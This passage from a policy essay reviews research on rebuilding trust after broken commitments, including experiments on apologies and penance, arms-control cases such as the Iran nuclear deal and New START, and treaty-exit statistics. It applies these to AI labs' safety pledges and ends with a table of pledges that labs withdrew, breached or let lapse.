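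An apology generally worked better than a denial when the candidate was accused of incompetence. When she was accused of dishonesty, viewers thought more highly of her integrity after a denial, and were more willing to hire her and give her responsibility. Kim and colleagues explain this by what people infer from a single act. People take one home run as proof of ability because a poor player could not have hit it. They also take one theft as proof of dishonesty, because they assume that an honest person would never steal, while a dishonest one behaves well whenever it is useful. An apology for a mistake therefore admits something that people readily excuse, but an apology for dishonesty confirms a flaw that later good behaviour does little to disprove.

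In a second experiment, 444 students also read an official ruling that the applicant was guilty or innocent. Overall, a guilty ruling damaged trust more if she had denied the accusation than if she had apologised. But when the offence was deliberate, students trusted her about as little after a false denial as after an apology on most measures. Kim and colleagues warn that this gives guilty people a reason to lie. Neither response fully repaired trust, and ratings generally stayed below those that a separate group had given before hearing the accusation.

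*An Empirical Examination of Organisational Trust Recovery* compared six organisational responses to the two kinds of violation, and it too found that apology and denial worked best with customers. But a lab that has deleted a pledge from a public document cannot deny the deletion. It can only argue about its motive, for instance by saying that new evidence changed its mind. Motives are often open to argument. The tax return was the same in both versions of the interview, and only the explanation differed. Likewise, a lab that publishes its test results a month late may look disorganised to one regulator and evasive to another.

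### Is trust easier to destroy than to create?

The best-known general answer is the psychologist Paul Slovic's claim that trust is easier to destroy than to create, which became known as the asymmetry principle. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993), Slovic argued that conflicts over risky technologies come more from distrust than from public ignorance, and that social and technological change systematically destroys trust.

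In a survey about an imaginary nuclear power plant, archived as *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992* (Slovic, 1998), respondents read 45 possible news events and rated how much each would raise or lower their trust in the plant's managers. They rated bad news as having a much larger effect than good news. *Restoring trustworthiness after adverse events* (Nakayachi and Watabe, 2005) reports that only one event raised trust substantially, in which the plant set up an advisory board of local citizens and environmentalists with legal authority to shut the plant down.

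Later researchers questioned whether this asymmetry was a general law. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food and also found that bad news had the larger effect. But people tend to give more weight to news that fits what they already believe, so part of the asymmetry may reflect an existing dislike of the technology. Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (2002), in *New Information and Social Trust*, ran two surveys and found that people's reactions depended on both whether the news was good or bad and how much they had trusted the industry beforehand.

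The type of event also matters. An accident is a specific, dated event, while safe operation is mostly an absence of events, so lists of good and bad news rarely contain comparable items. Eiser and White (2005), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding*, argue that people trust others more when they seem knowledgeable, honest and similar to themselves. A single event may affect only one of these judgements. If Kim and colleagues are right about how people interpret a single success or failure, the asymmetry should also weaken or reverse when the news is about competence.

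Prior attitudes may make lost trust harder to rebuild than Slovic's principle alone implies. If bad news only carries more weight than good news, as it can even under Bayes' rule, enough good news eventually outweighs it. But if people who distrust a lab also give less weight to its good conduct, the lab needs better conduct to regain their trust than it once needed to keep it, which would be a form of hysteresis. Nakayachi and Watabe found some support for this in two experiments on how companies respond to safety incidents. A company's response made less difference to students who had disliked the company from the start than to those who had liked it. However, the students who disliked the company had not lost trust in it through an earlier breach, and neither experiment followed their opinions over time.

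### Amends that cost something

An untrustworthy partner can apologize and make promises as easily as a trustworthy one. In *When Talk Is Not Cheap*, Bottom, Gibson and colleagues (2002) tested whether it helps if the partner also gives something up. They had 225 students play a repeated game with a programmed partner. Each side earned 3.6 points in a round if both cooperated and 0.03 if neither did. If only one cooperated, that player got nothing and the other got 4.

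After 5 or 15 rounds of cooperation, the partner defected for several rounds, then apologised and proposed cooperating again. Some students received only the apology and proposal. Others were also offered penance, which meant one or two rounds in which the partner would cooperate and let the student take the 4 points. The main test was how often students cooperated in the last five rounds. The experimenter had announced the end in advance, so purely selfish players had no reason to cooperate at all.

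Students who had received only words cooperated in an average of 2.16 of those five rounds, compared with 3.50 after one round of penance and 3.32 after two, so the larger offer did no better than the smaller one. Even two rounds of penance gave back only 8 of the roughly 21 points the average student had missed out on by the time the penance began. Bottom and colleagues conclude that the penance worked mainly as a signal that the partner was serious about cooperating.

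Some students got an open-ended offer, and its wording seemed to matter. When the partner asked what it would take for them to cooperate again, 26 of 43 asked for nothing, and those 26 cooperated in an average of only 1.15 of the last five rounds. Bottom and colleagues suspected that the question put the burden of repair on the victim, so they recruited 40 more students and had the partner ask what it could do to get them to cooperate. These students cooperated in an average of 3.85 rounds, and all of them cooperated at least once. They asked for an average of 1.45 rounds of penance, again less than they had lost. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers added this group later instead of assigning students to the two wordings at random.

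Which explanation for the defection worked best depended on how long the two sides had cooperated. Among students who got an open-ended offer, those who had cooperated for only 5 rounds went on to cooperate more if the partner admitted defecting on purpose than if it blamed a mistake by the experimenter (3.60 rounds against 2.32). After 15 rounds of cooperation, blaming the experimenter worked better, although that difference was not significant. Students with the longer history also sent more insults and more accusations of lying. A long record of cooperation may therefore make people more likely to believe an excuse, but angrier if they don't believe it.

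Amends probably have to reach a minimum size to work. Imada and colleagues (2023) found that adding a trivial sum of money to an organisation's apology made it no more effective than words alone. A lab's amends may not have to match the harm, but other people have to recognise them as a real sacrifice. Delaying a profitable release would probably qualify, but a small research grant probably would not.

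### Penalties that a company chooses and penalties it has to accept

People can also signal that they are trustworthy by putting up something they will lose if they cheat, which economists call posting a hostage. Nakayachi and Watabe tested whether this still works when a company is forced to do it. In their second experiment, 313 Japanese students rated a well-known fast-food chain and then read that it had been using chicken from a country with an outbreak of bird flu. In one version, the chain offered to let a committee of academics and consumer representatives inspect it on demand, and promised to shut down its operation if they found any deception. In another, it accepted the same terms after the government and consumer groups demanded them. In both, the committee found nothing wrong and disbanded. A third version did not mention inspections.

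Students rated the chain's honesty and concern for customers on a five-point scale before and after reading. The rating fell by 0.86 with no inspections and by 0.70 with imposed inspections, a difference that was not significant. It fell by only 0.02 with voluntary inspections. Voluntary inspections had a similar advantage over imposed ones in the first experiment, which was about a maker of electric pianos that could shock users.

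Imposed inspections did little to improve students' opinion of the chain's character, but they left students about as willing to eat there as voluntary inspections did (3.71 and 3.73 out of 5, compared with 3.33 when there were no inspections). Taste and convenience also affect where people eat, which may have hidden a difference between imposed and voluntary inspections. Students thought future incidents were about equally likely in all three versions.

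A third experiment, with 44 students, used real money. Each student could send up to 500 yen to a partner, who would triple it and could then return to share it or leave with everything. The partner left a wallet and phone in the room as security, either by offering to or because the experimenter had asked. Students sent about the same amount in both cases. They then played again without the security. Students whose partner had volunteered it sent more than before, and those whose partner had been asked for it sent less. The sample is small, but the result fits the idea that an imposed safeguard supports trust only while it is in place.

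In a 2002 study described in Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Doing Away with Lawyers*, Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan found that trust fell sharply after the loss of a safeguard. In each of four rounds, one player could keep $8 or entrust it to a second player, who would receive $24. The second player could then split the money equally or keep $20 and return $4. Some pairs had a binding contract for the first two rounds, and all of the first players in these pairs entrusted their money. When the second player then rejected the contract, only about 40% of the first players entrusted their money. In pairs that never had a contract, about 86% of first players entrusted their money at the start, and there was no such drop in the third round.

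Malhotra and Murnighan argue that when people have a contract, they credit it for their partner's good behaviour and so learn nothing about the partner. That is plausible, but rejecting a contract also arouses suspicion, and the comparison does not separate the two effects. Both could occur in AI governance. If a government repealed a law that had required safety testing, observers would not know which labs had been testing only because they had to. They would have a further reason to doubt any lab that had lobbied for the repeal.

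Evidence from business is less one-sided. Laura Poppo and Todd Zenger found that contracts and trust support each other, according to *Empirical research shows contracts form the basis for trust in business relationships* (Washington University in St. Louis). In *Trust and collaboration in the aftermath of conflict*, Malhotra and Lumineau (2011) studied firms deciding whether to keep working together after a costly dispute. Contract terms that controlled the other side's behaviour raised trust in its competence but lowered trust in its goodwill, and on balance made continued collaboration less likely. Terms that helped the two sides coordinate their work raised trust in competence and made continued collaboration more likely.

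Sitkin and Roth's *Explaining the Limited Effectiveness of Legalistic "Remedies" for Trust/Distrust* offers a theory that fits these results. Formal rules can reassure people that a partner will do a task reliably, but not that it shares their values. A regulator that imposes audits after a breach might therefore get a lab to act safely but still not trust its good faith, and would have to keep the audits in place. Once a law requires inspections, a lab can no longer show good faith by volunteering for them, and has to offer more than the law demands.

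### From students to companies and states

Most of the participants were students dealing with strangers, and their sessions lasted an hour or two. No experiment followed trust for months. The relationships were also new, and Schweitzer and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that a breach does more harm in an established one. The angrier messages after 15 rounds of cooperation are consistent with this.

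Companies also differ from the partners in these games. A company can dismiss the executives who broke a promise, and observers may then treat it as a new party with a clean record. But its promises are also weaker, because the people who made them may leave or be overruled. Those who deal with a lab may also have less choice than the players did. A participant who distrusted the partner could keep the $6, but a government that distrusts a leading AI lab may have few other suppliers. It might keep using the lab's models without believing its safety claims, much as students were willing to eat at a chain whose honesty they doubted. Continued contracts would then be poor evidence that trust had recovered.

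Some of these patterns also appear outside the laboratory. After officials found a cow with BSE in Japan, the government greatly tightened its checks on beef. Nakayachi and Watabe recount that consumers still avoided it, and that trust in producers did not return for a long time. This matches their finding that imposed monitoring does little for a company's reputation, but the consumers may just have feared the disease. Bottom and colleagues describe blood feuds between Montenegrin clans, in which the wronged clan often declined most of the compensation it was offered. One clan's leader was offered a huge pile of weapons and took only the gun that had killed his brother. Like the students, these clans seem to have cared more about the offer than about its value.

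There is less evidence about states. In *Do reconciliation events serve as a conciliatory signal?*, Ohtsubo, Himichi and colleagues ran four studies with 1,600 participants, who read about a national leader making a gesture towards a rival country. The first two studies suggested that a substantial concession matters, such as publicly giving up something in dispute. That resembles the finding on penance, but the participants were individuals judging a story, and governments also have to consider their own security and domestic opponents. Bottom and colleagues speculate that the open-ended reparations the Allies imposed on Germany in 1919 might have helped relations if Germany had offered them first, but this can't be tested. *International Reputation Costs and Assurances* (2024) notes that few empirical studies have examined whether, and under what conditions, a state's reputation suffers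 when it violates a commitment to peace.

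## What followed when states broke or left arms-control agreements?

Governments have made, broken and left arms-control agreements for more than fifty years, and some of the lost commitments have not been restored. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran never recovered from the American withdrawal in 2018, and the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear weapons expired in February 2026 without a successor. But the United States and the Soviet Union signed two of the most far-reaching arms treaties ever in 1987 and 1991, soon after each had gone back on an earlier agreement.

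### The Iran nuclear deal

In July 2015, Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. It would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, enough for a power station but far below the roughly 90% needed for weapons, and keep a stock of no more than 300 kg. Iran shipped nearly all its enriched uranium to Russia, removed about two thirds of its centrifuges (the machines that enrich it) and gave wide access to inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. American officials estimated that Iran would need about a year to make enough material for a bomb, up from two or three months.

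President Obama did not submit the Iran nuclear deal to the Senate as a treaty, which would have needed a two-thirds majority. President Trump could therefore leave it by announcement. He did so on 8 May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits. Trump objected that the main limits would expire after 10 to 15 years, and that the deal ignored Iran's missiles and the armed groups it backed. The United States restored its sanctions within six months. Britain, France and Germany stayed in the deal, but most of their companies left Iran to avoid American penalties, so Iran lost much of the benefit.

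Iran kept to the limits for another year. From May 2019 it dropped them one by one, roughly every 60 days, and described each step as reversible if sanctions relief returned. It exceeded the limit on its enriched uranium stock, then the limit on enrichment, then expanded its work on advanced centrifuges and began enriching at its plant inside a mountain at Fordow. Like temporary punishment in a repeated game, these steps left the other side able to restore cooperation. Later steps were harder to undo. After the assassination of a leading Iranian nuclear scientist in November 2020, Iran's parliament ordered enrichment to 20% and an end to the extra inspections. In April 2021, days after sabotage at the Natanz plant, Iran began enriching to 60%.

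By then, the original cause of the collapse was gone. Joe Biden had promised to rejoin the deal if Iran returned to its limits, and the two governments began indirect talks in Vienna that month. Iran wanted a guarantee that no later president would withdraw again. Biden's negotiators replied that a president cannot bind a successor, except perhaps through a treaty, which the Senate would not have approved. As a substitute, Iran reportedly wanted to store its advanced centrifuges under seal instead of destroying them, so that it could restart quickly if the United States left. The talks came close to agreement in March 2022 and again in August, but stalled over guarantees, the American listing of Iran's Revolutionary Guards as terrorists, and an IAEA inquiry into uranium traces at undeclared sites. That autumn, Iran's crackdown on protesters and its supply of drones to Russia ended most Western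 interest in a deal.

Even a full return to the 2015 terms would not have restored the situation of 2015. Iranian engineers had learned to build and run much faster centrifuges, and no agreement could take that knowledge away. American officials reportedly concluded in early 2022 that the old limits would now leave Iran well under a year from having enough material for a bomb. Iran had also withheld surveillance recordings from the IAEA since February 2021, and in June 2022 it removed 27 of the agency's cameras, leaving a gap in the record that reinstalling them could not fill.

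Trump's second administration opened new talks in April 2025 and later demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium altogether. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites on 22 June. The IAEA estimated that Iran then held about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. In September, Britain, France and Germany used the deal's quick "snapback" clause to restore UN sanctions, but the deal had no similarly quick way to restore the limits on Iran.

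The two sides were at war again in 2026. In June they signed a 14-point memorandum on ending it, and the IAEA's chief said he expected inspections to go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Iran said inspections would happen only after a final deal, according to AP's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026). Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that by November inspectors had still not entered the bombed sites, and nobody outside Iran could account for the highly enriched uranium. The only inspections of the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power station. In December, Iran's nuclear chief said that the IAEA had no inspectors in the country and that the Leader had not authorized talks, according to the state broadcaster Press TV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran;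 Leader has not authorized talks* (2026). Iran also refuses to send its enriched uranium abroad, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*, although it did so within months of signing the 2015 deal.

The failed attempt to revive the Iran nuclear deal in 2021–22 is the closest arms control has come to a test of hysteresis. Trump, who had withdrawn the United States from the deal, was out of office and Biden wanted to rejoin, but 17 months of talks did not restore it. The test is imperfect because some of the pressure on the deal remained. American sanctions stayed in force throughout, a harder-line government took office in Tehran in August 2021, and Iran had good reason to fear that Trump or someone similar would win the 2024 election. Its demand for a guarantee against another withdrawal reflected that fear as much as the first withdrawal.

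The deal passes the second test, because Iran had accepted a president's word in 2015 and wanted more in 2021. The Americans also raised their terms, but this was partly because Iran's technology had advanced, and more capable models create the same complication in AI. The deal also passes the third test. Biden offered roughly what Obama had, but Iran valued the offer less because of what had happened in between. The fourth test is inconclusive. The gap has widened over eight years, but sabotage, assassination and war kept adding to it, so it is impossible to tell whether it would have closed without them.

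Verification has also become harder. Former officials told Furlong, in *Veterans Of Iran Talks Say Verification Will Be 'Heavy Slog'*, that success would depend on the scale, scope and degree of inspectors' access. After a long gap, inspectors have to reconstruct what Iran made and where it went before they can confirm whether anything is missing. They would therefore need more access than in 2016 to reach the same confidence, even if every Iranian official now told the truth.

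### From the ABM Treaty to New START

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted the defences that the United States and the Soviet Union could build against each other's missiles, on the theory that neither would strike first if it could not stop the retaliation. President George W. Bush wanted defences against countries such as North Korea. He gave six months' notice in December 2001 and left the treaty in June 2002, which ended its limits on missile defence. An opinion article in The Moscow Times (2018) argues that the exit damaged confidence and became a serious obstacle to cooperation on other nuclear matters. Russia abandoned START II, a treaty on long-range weapons, the day after the exit took effect. But arms control continued. Bush and Putin had signed a new treaty to cut deployed warheads three weeks before the exit, and their successors signed New START in 2010.

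The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. From 2014, the United States accused Russia of violating the treaty with a new cruise missile, and Russia denied this. The United States, under Trump, withdrew in August 2019 and tested a missile of the banned range within weeks. Russia promised not to deploy such missiles first, then dropped that promise in August 2025. In this case a breach came before the withdrawal, and both governments have since decided they want the weapons.

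The 1992 Open Skies Treaty let more than 30 countries fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. Trump took the United States out in November 2020, citing Russian restrictions on flights. Biden had criticised the exit. Within two weeks of his taking office in January 2021, he and Putin extended New START by five years, just before it was due to expire. But in May 2021 the Biden administration told Russia that it would not rejoin Open Skies, again citing Russian violations, and Russia left that December.

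Within a few months, and dealing with the same Russian government, President Biden extended New START, which was still in force, and decided not to rejoin Open Skies, which the United States had already left. This is what one would expect if a commitment is easier to keep than to restore. Biden could extend New START without the Senate, whereas rejoining Open Skies would probably have required a new two-thirds vote, and the US Air Force was already retiring its observation aircraft. The comparison is imperfect because New START mattered far more. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads, while satellites could do much of what the Open Skies flights did.

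New START also provided for mutual inspections, which stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States tried to restart them in August 2022, Russia refused, saying sanctions made it hard for its own inspectors to travel. In February 2023, Putin suspended Russia's participation but said it would keep to the numerical limits. Russia had invaded Ukraine before it refused the inspections, and the war would be enough to explain the refusal. The case is therefore not clear evidence of hysteresis, even though the inspections stopped for a temporary reason and did not resume once it had passed.

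New START expired on 5 February 2026, and nothing has replaced it. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. Putin had offered to keep the treaty's limits for a year if the United States did the same, Mamrov (2026) recalls in *Гатилов*. Washington preferred to seek a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* ("How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good", 2026). DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, reports that a Kremlin spokesman was still saying in late September that talks should have begun "yesterday".

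Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and pledged a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no plans for arms-control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has little reason to accept limits because its arsenal is much smaller than the other two. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts it at more than 600 warheads, compared with over 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. American terms are stiffer than in 2010, and China's growing arsenal explains this better than any broken promise does.

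By contrast, inspections resumed after an earlier lapse. START I, the treaty before New START, expired in December 2009 with no successor in force, and inspections stopped. They restarted after New START took effect 14 months later. Negotiators had been close to agreement when START I expired, and neither side had withdrawn from it. A gap between treaties does not have to do lasting damage if both governments want to close it.

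### Treaties signed soon after a breach

In 1983, American satellites spotted a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, because one deep inside could help guide a missile defence. Soviet officials insisted the radar was for tracking satellites. The Reagan administration called it a violation, and later made its removal a condition of any new treaty on long-range weapons. In September 1989, the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, agreed to dismantle it without conditions, and a month later he told the Soviet parliament that it had been a clear violation. START I, which made deep cuts in long-range weapons, followed in July 1991.

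In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, apologising for a deliberate offence did little to restore trust. The Soviet Union backed its admission more convincingly, by demolishing an installation that had cost hundreds of millions of roubles. The demolition resembled the penance that Bottom and colleagues tested, except that the United States had demanded it. Soviet leaders also badly wanted to reduce military spending at the time, so they might have got their treaty even with a less candid confession.

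The United States signed the SALT II treaty on long-range weapons in 1979 but never ratified it, though both sides said they would respect its limits. In November 1986, Reagan deliberately exceeded one of those limits by putting another bomber armed with cruise missiles into service, citing Soviet violations. The two countries still signed the INF Treaty in December 1987. This is only weak evidence that trust recovers quickly, because SALT II would have expired at the end of 1985 even if the Senate had approved it, and the excess was small and public. The Soviet Union also had a strong interest in removing American missiles in West Germany that could reach its territory in minutes.

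The table applies the four tests to the cases between Washington and Moscow. For three of the four agreements that failed, the original pressure has not ended.

| Case | Did it return once the pressure eased? | Did a return need stronger terms? | Did the past count against an equal offer? | Has the gap lasted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty, US exit in 2002 | Untested, as the US still wants missile defences | Untested | Little sign, given the treaties of 2002 and 2010 | 24 years, but only for limits on defences |
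| INF Treaty, US exit in 2019 | Untested, as both sides want the missiles | Untested | Unclear | Seven years |
| Open Skies, US exit in 2020 | No, despite a new US president | Probably, because of the Senate | Unclear, as the US said Russian violations continued | Six years |
| New START, expired in 2026 | Untested, as hostility continues | The US wants China included | Unclear | Ten months |
| Krasnoyarsk radar, breach admitted in 1989 | Yes | Yes, removal of the radar and later on-site inspection | Yes, until the Soviet Union gave up the radar | No, START I took under two years |
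| SALT II, US excess in 1986 | The old limits did not, but a new treaty followed | Yes, on-site inspection | Little sign | No, the INF Treaty took about a year |

Both recoveries came with stricter terms than the agreements before them. The ABM and SALT treaties had relied on satellites and other remote monitoring, while the INF Treaty and START I allowed on-site inspections. This change probably reflects a new Soviet willingness to accept inspections rather than a higher return threshold after a breach. American negotiators had wanted on-site inspections since the 1950s, long before either breach, but the Soviet Union had always refused them.

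### New leaders and inspectors

Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in March 1985, and it is hard to imagine the treaties of 1987 and 1991 without that change in leadership. The Soviet government had begun the Krasnoyarsk radar under Leonid Brezhnev, so Gorbachev's ministers could admit the violation without admitting that they had planned it. They still defended the radar for four years before doing so. Shevardnadze said the leadership had needed time to learn the truth.

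A new leader did not save the Iran deal. Biden could disown Trump's withdrawal as easily as Gorbachev's ministers disowned Brezhnev's radar, but his election also reminded Iran that the next president could reverse the policy again. A change of leader is therefore more useful for explaining a past breach than for reassuring others about the future. American officials worried about who might succeed Gorbachev even though the Soviet Union had no scheduled elections that could remove him.

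Inspectors let the superpowers sign treaties without much trust in each other. Under the INF Treaty, each side could station inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile factories, and the two destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. Inspections made hiding a missile considerably risky. Levine's model of reputation predicts this benefit of inspection.

The Iran deal had even more intrusive inspections, and they worked for as long as it lasted. They checked whether Iran was hiding anything, but the deal failed because the United States openly withdrew, and inspectors can't check what a future president will decide. Regulators would face the same problem with a lab that publicly drops a pledge, because auditors could confirm that the lab follows its current rules but not how long it will keep them.

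### Two statistical studies

These cases are few, and each had its own causes. Schmidt (2023), in *Damaged Relations*, looked for a general pattern in the United Nations' register of treaties. The data cover 2,579 multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2010, with 74,255 ratifications and 572 unilateral exits, in which one country left while others stayed bound. Because one exit can encourage others, Schmidt focused on the 222 exits that were the first from their treaty.

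The study measures cooperation by counting how often other countries ratify treaties to which the leaver already belongs. It then compares countries that were members of the abandoned treaty with similar countries that were not:

effect = (members after − members before) − (non-members after − non-members before)

Schmidt illustrates this with a small example. Two members together ratify three treaties with the leaver before the exit and one after it, so their average falls by 1, from 1.5 to 0.5. Four non-members together ratify four before and two after, so their average falls by 0.5, from 1 to 0.5. The estimated effect of the exit is the difference between these changes, −0.5 treaties per member. Subtracting the non-members' change removes anything that affected both groups, such as a general decline in treaty-making. Before making the comparison, Schmidt matched members to non-members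 with similar trade, power, political systems and earlier cooperation with the leaver.

After a state left a treaty, the remaining members ratified on average 7.9% fewer treaties with it over the seven years from the exit. For a typical treaty with 25 members, that means about 29 fewer ratifications out of an expected 368. The drop was 5.3% one year after the exit and 9.8% after four years. Ten years after the exit, members' average cooperation with the state that left was still below its earlier level, while non-members' behaviour did not change.

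A simple Bayesian account of reputation does not explain the contrast between members and non-members, because every government can see that a country has left a treaty and should therefore trust it less. Schmidt argues that the experience of having a partner leave matters in its own right. When the United States left the Iran deal, Iran's president said that it had destroyed mutual trust, while Australia's prime minister expressed regret but pointed out that Trump had promised to leave. If AI companies' promises work the same way, a lab that breaks a joint pledge would lose more trust among fellow signatories than among non-signatories.

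Ten years is a long time for cooperation to stay reduced, but the 8% decline leaves most of it intact and may yet fade. The study doesn't show what happens if a country comes back, which is the question hysteresis raises. It also provides little evidence about small groups, such as the dozen or so AI companies with safety frameworks or the two parties to most US–Russian arms treaties. In a separate analysis by treaty size, exits from treaties with fewer than 19 members had no statistically significant association with later cooperation. Schmidt left out bilateral treaties because the UN register rarely shows which side ended them. The data therefore exclude the ABM, INF and New START treaties, and they stop before the exits from the Iran deal and Open Skies. Only nine of the 222 exits concerned security.

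One of those nine was France's departure from NATO's military arrangements in 1966. President Johnson ordered American officials to avoid reprisals "no matter what the temptation", but senior American and West German officials sought harsher terms from France in later negotiations. NATO members ratified fewer treaties with France after 1966, but by 1972 their cooperation had returned to its earlier level. Charles de Gaulle, who had ordered the exit, left office in 1969 and died in 1970, and the allies had widely expected to outlast him. Schmidt found, however, that the average damage was about the same whether or not the departing state changed its leader within six years.

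Researchers can study returns to international organisations directly, because the organisation usually still exists when a former member wants to come back. In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026) counted 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022 and found that about half of the countries later returned. In an article for Good Authority, a political science website, they add that almost 80% of countries suspended by an organisation also came back.

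The United States left UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, under Reagan in the 1980s, returned in 2003, left again in 2018, returned in 2023, and is due to leave a third time at the end of 2026. The Netherlands left the International Whaling Commission in 1959 and again in 1970, returning after three years the first time and seven the second. These repeated returns suggest that leaving does not usually lead to a permanent break.

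The other half had not returned, and the figure combines two kinds of return. Some countries came back after their own politics changed, which suggests that membership depends on current conditions. Others came back on better terms after the organisation had reformed. The second kind would fit hysteresis if the old terms had once been enough to keep those countries in, but the studies don't report how common each kind is. Countries that left recently have also had less time to return. The count excludes treaties without a permanent organisation, such as New START, where one side's exit leaves nothing to rejoin.

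*The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) found that analysts rated countries as politically riskier after they left international organisations, and that other states became less likely to sign treaties with them or elect them to the UN Security Council. The material losses were limited on average, perhaps because governments tend to leave organisations they can do without.

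### Did bad relations cause both the exit and the silence afterwards?

When relations between two governments worsen, they may leave old treaties and refuse to sign new ones for that reason. Leaving would then be a symptom of the worsening relations and would do no damage of its own. Schmidt calls this the byproduct argument, and much of the case evidence fits it.

Putin suspended New START in a speech about the war in Ukraine, and the war alone could explain why no successor exists. Several American exits also came from Trump's general dislike of such agreements. ASPI Strategist's *Withdrawal from Open Skies Treaty confirms US foreign policy decay under Trump* quotes a nonproliferation specialist who attributed the exit entirely to Republicans' view of international agreements as a stain on American sovereignty, rather than to the treaty itself. A Baker Institute commentary, written as the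 INF Treaty was collapsing, noted that Trump had also called New START a "bad deal". On this view, the administration's dislike of the old treaties is enough to explain why it has not negotiated new ones, whether or not the exits damaged trust.

The late 1980s also suggest that breaches do not do great and lasting harm by themselves. Both superpowers had recently gone back on agreements, and their relations had been very poor in the early 1980s. Yet once their interests aligned, they signed two major treaties in under four years. If the breaches had done such harm, these treaties should have taken much longer.

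Organisations show a similar pattern. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that countries are more likely to leave when their preferences have moved away from those of other members, or when their power is declining. Exits can therefore look contagious even when countries are not reacting to one another. Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, and eight more countries had left by 2017. They may have been reacting to Britain, as labs in the coordination model react to one another, or they may have had the same complaints. More often, other members stay. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (2024), also by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, argues that the remaining members may band together, and that losing one member rarely ends an organisation.

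Schmidt tested whether the drop in cooperation was a byproduct of relations that were already getting worse. Until the exit, members' cooperation with the leaver followed the same path as that of matched non-members. Schmidt also pretended that each exit had happened one to five years earlier and found no consistent drop after these false dates. Finally, the leavers did not turn away from treaty members more than from other states, so the change came from the members.

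These tests are better at ruling out a slow decline in relations than a sudden quarrel. If a new government adopts a policy that offends a treaty's members and leaves the treaty in the same year, yearly data cannot separate the effects of the two. One of the false dates also produced a drop. The fall in economic and security cooperation after exits from human rights and environmental treaties seems to have begun before the exits, so an earlier falling-out may explain it.

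Withdrawal therefore probably does some damage of its own, but a decline of about 8% is far too small to explain why the United States and Russia have no nuclear limits between them. Their present hostility explains more. Iran is the hardest case to explain this way, because in 2021 Washington and Tehran both said they wanted the deal back, and their main disputes included whether Iran could trust American promises after the first withdrawal.

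### Why labs are not states

In a treaty, each party accepts limits in return for the others doing the same. When the United States left the INF Treaty, Russia also became legally free to deploy the missiles the treaty had banned. Most AI safety pledges are promises that each lab makes separately to governments and the public, so a lab that drops its pledge doesn't release other labs from theirs. Its rivals may follow for commercial reasons, but they had no agreement with the lab that would give them grounds to retaliate.

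An American president may need the votes of 67 senators to rejoin a treaty, while an AI lab's chief executive can restore a safety pledge in an afternoon. The restored pledge may convince fewer people because the executive could remove it just as quickly. Treaties usually require months of notice before a country leaves, which gives the other side time to prepare or bargain.

No authority can force the United States and Russia back into a treaty. But governments can compel an AI lab to keep a promise, as California has partly done with safety frameworks, whether or not the lab's rivals trust it. The Iran talks lacked such an enforcer, since no one could hold a future American president to a deal.

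Compliance is harder to check with AI, because satellites, which found the Krasnoyarsk radar while it was still under construction, can't show whether a lab has skipped a safety test. AI also changes faster. The Soviet Union admitted the violation six years after the radar was discovered, and the radar was still much the same. A lab that took six years to make amends would have long since replaced the models involved.

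## Which AI safety pledges have been broken or withdrawn?

By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each weakened at least one safety pledge. In most cases, the company withdrew the pledge in a document it published. Clear breaches are rarer and mostly involve late or missing paperwork. A few pledges have lapsed, meaning that the company neither kept them nor announced their end.

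| Pledge | What happened | Kind of retreat |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018: no AI for weapons | Google deleted the pledge in February 2025 | Withdrawal |
| OpenAI, July 2023: a fifth of its computing power for alignment research | OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, reportedly without having supplied the computing power | Quiet lapse |
| Google, July 2023: publish safety reports on major new models | The first report on Gemini 2.5 Pro came three weeks after the model | Breach, though Google disputes it |
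| Anthropic, September 2023: test models on a fixed schedule and by set methods | Anthropic admitted several small failures a year later | Breach |
| Anthropic, September 2023: pause if safeguards are not ready | Anthropic added an exception in October 2024 and dropped the pledge in February 2026 | Withdrawal |
| OpenAI, December 2023: no release of high-risk models without safeguards | OpenAI added an exception in April 2025 | Partial withdrawal |
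| Seoul signatories, May 2024: publish a safety framework by February 2025 | Mistral AI and Z.ai still had none in mid-2026 | Breach |

### Anthropic's promise to pause

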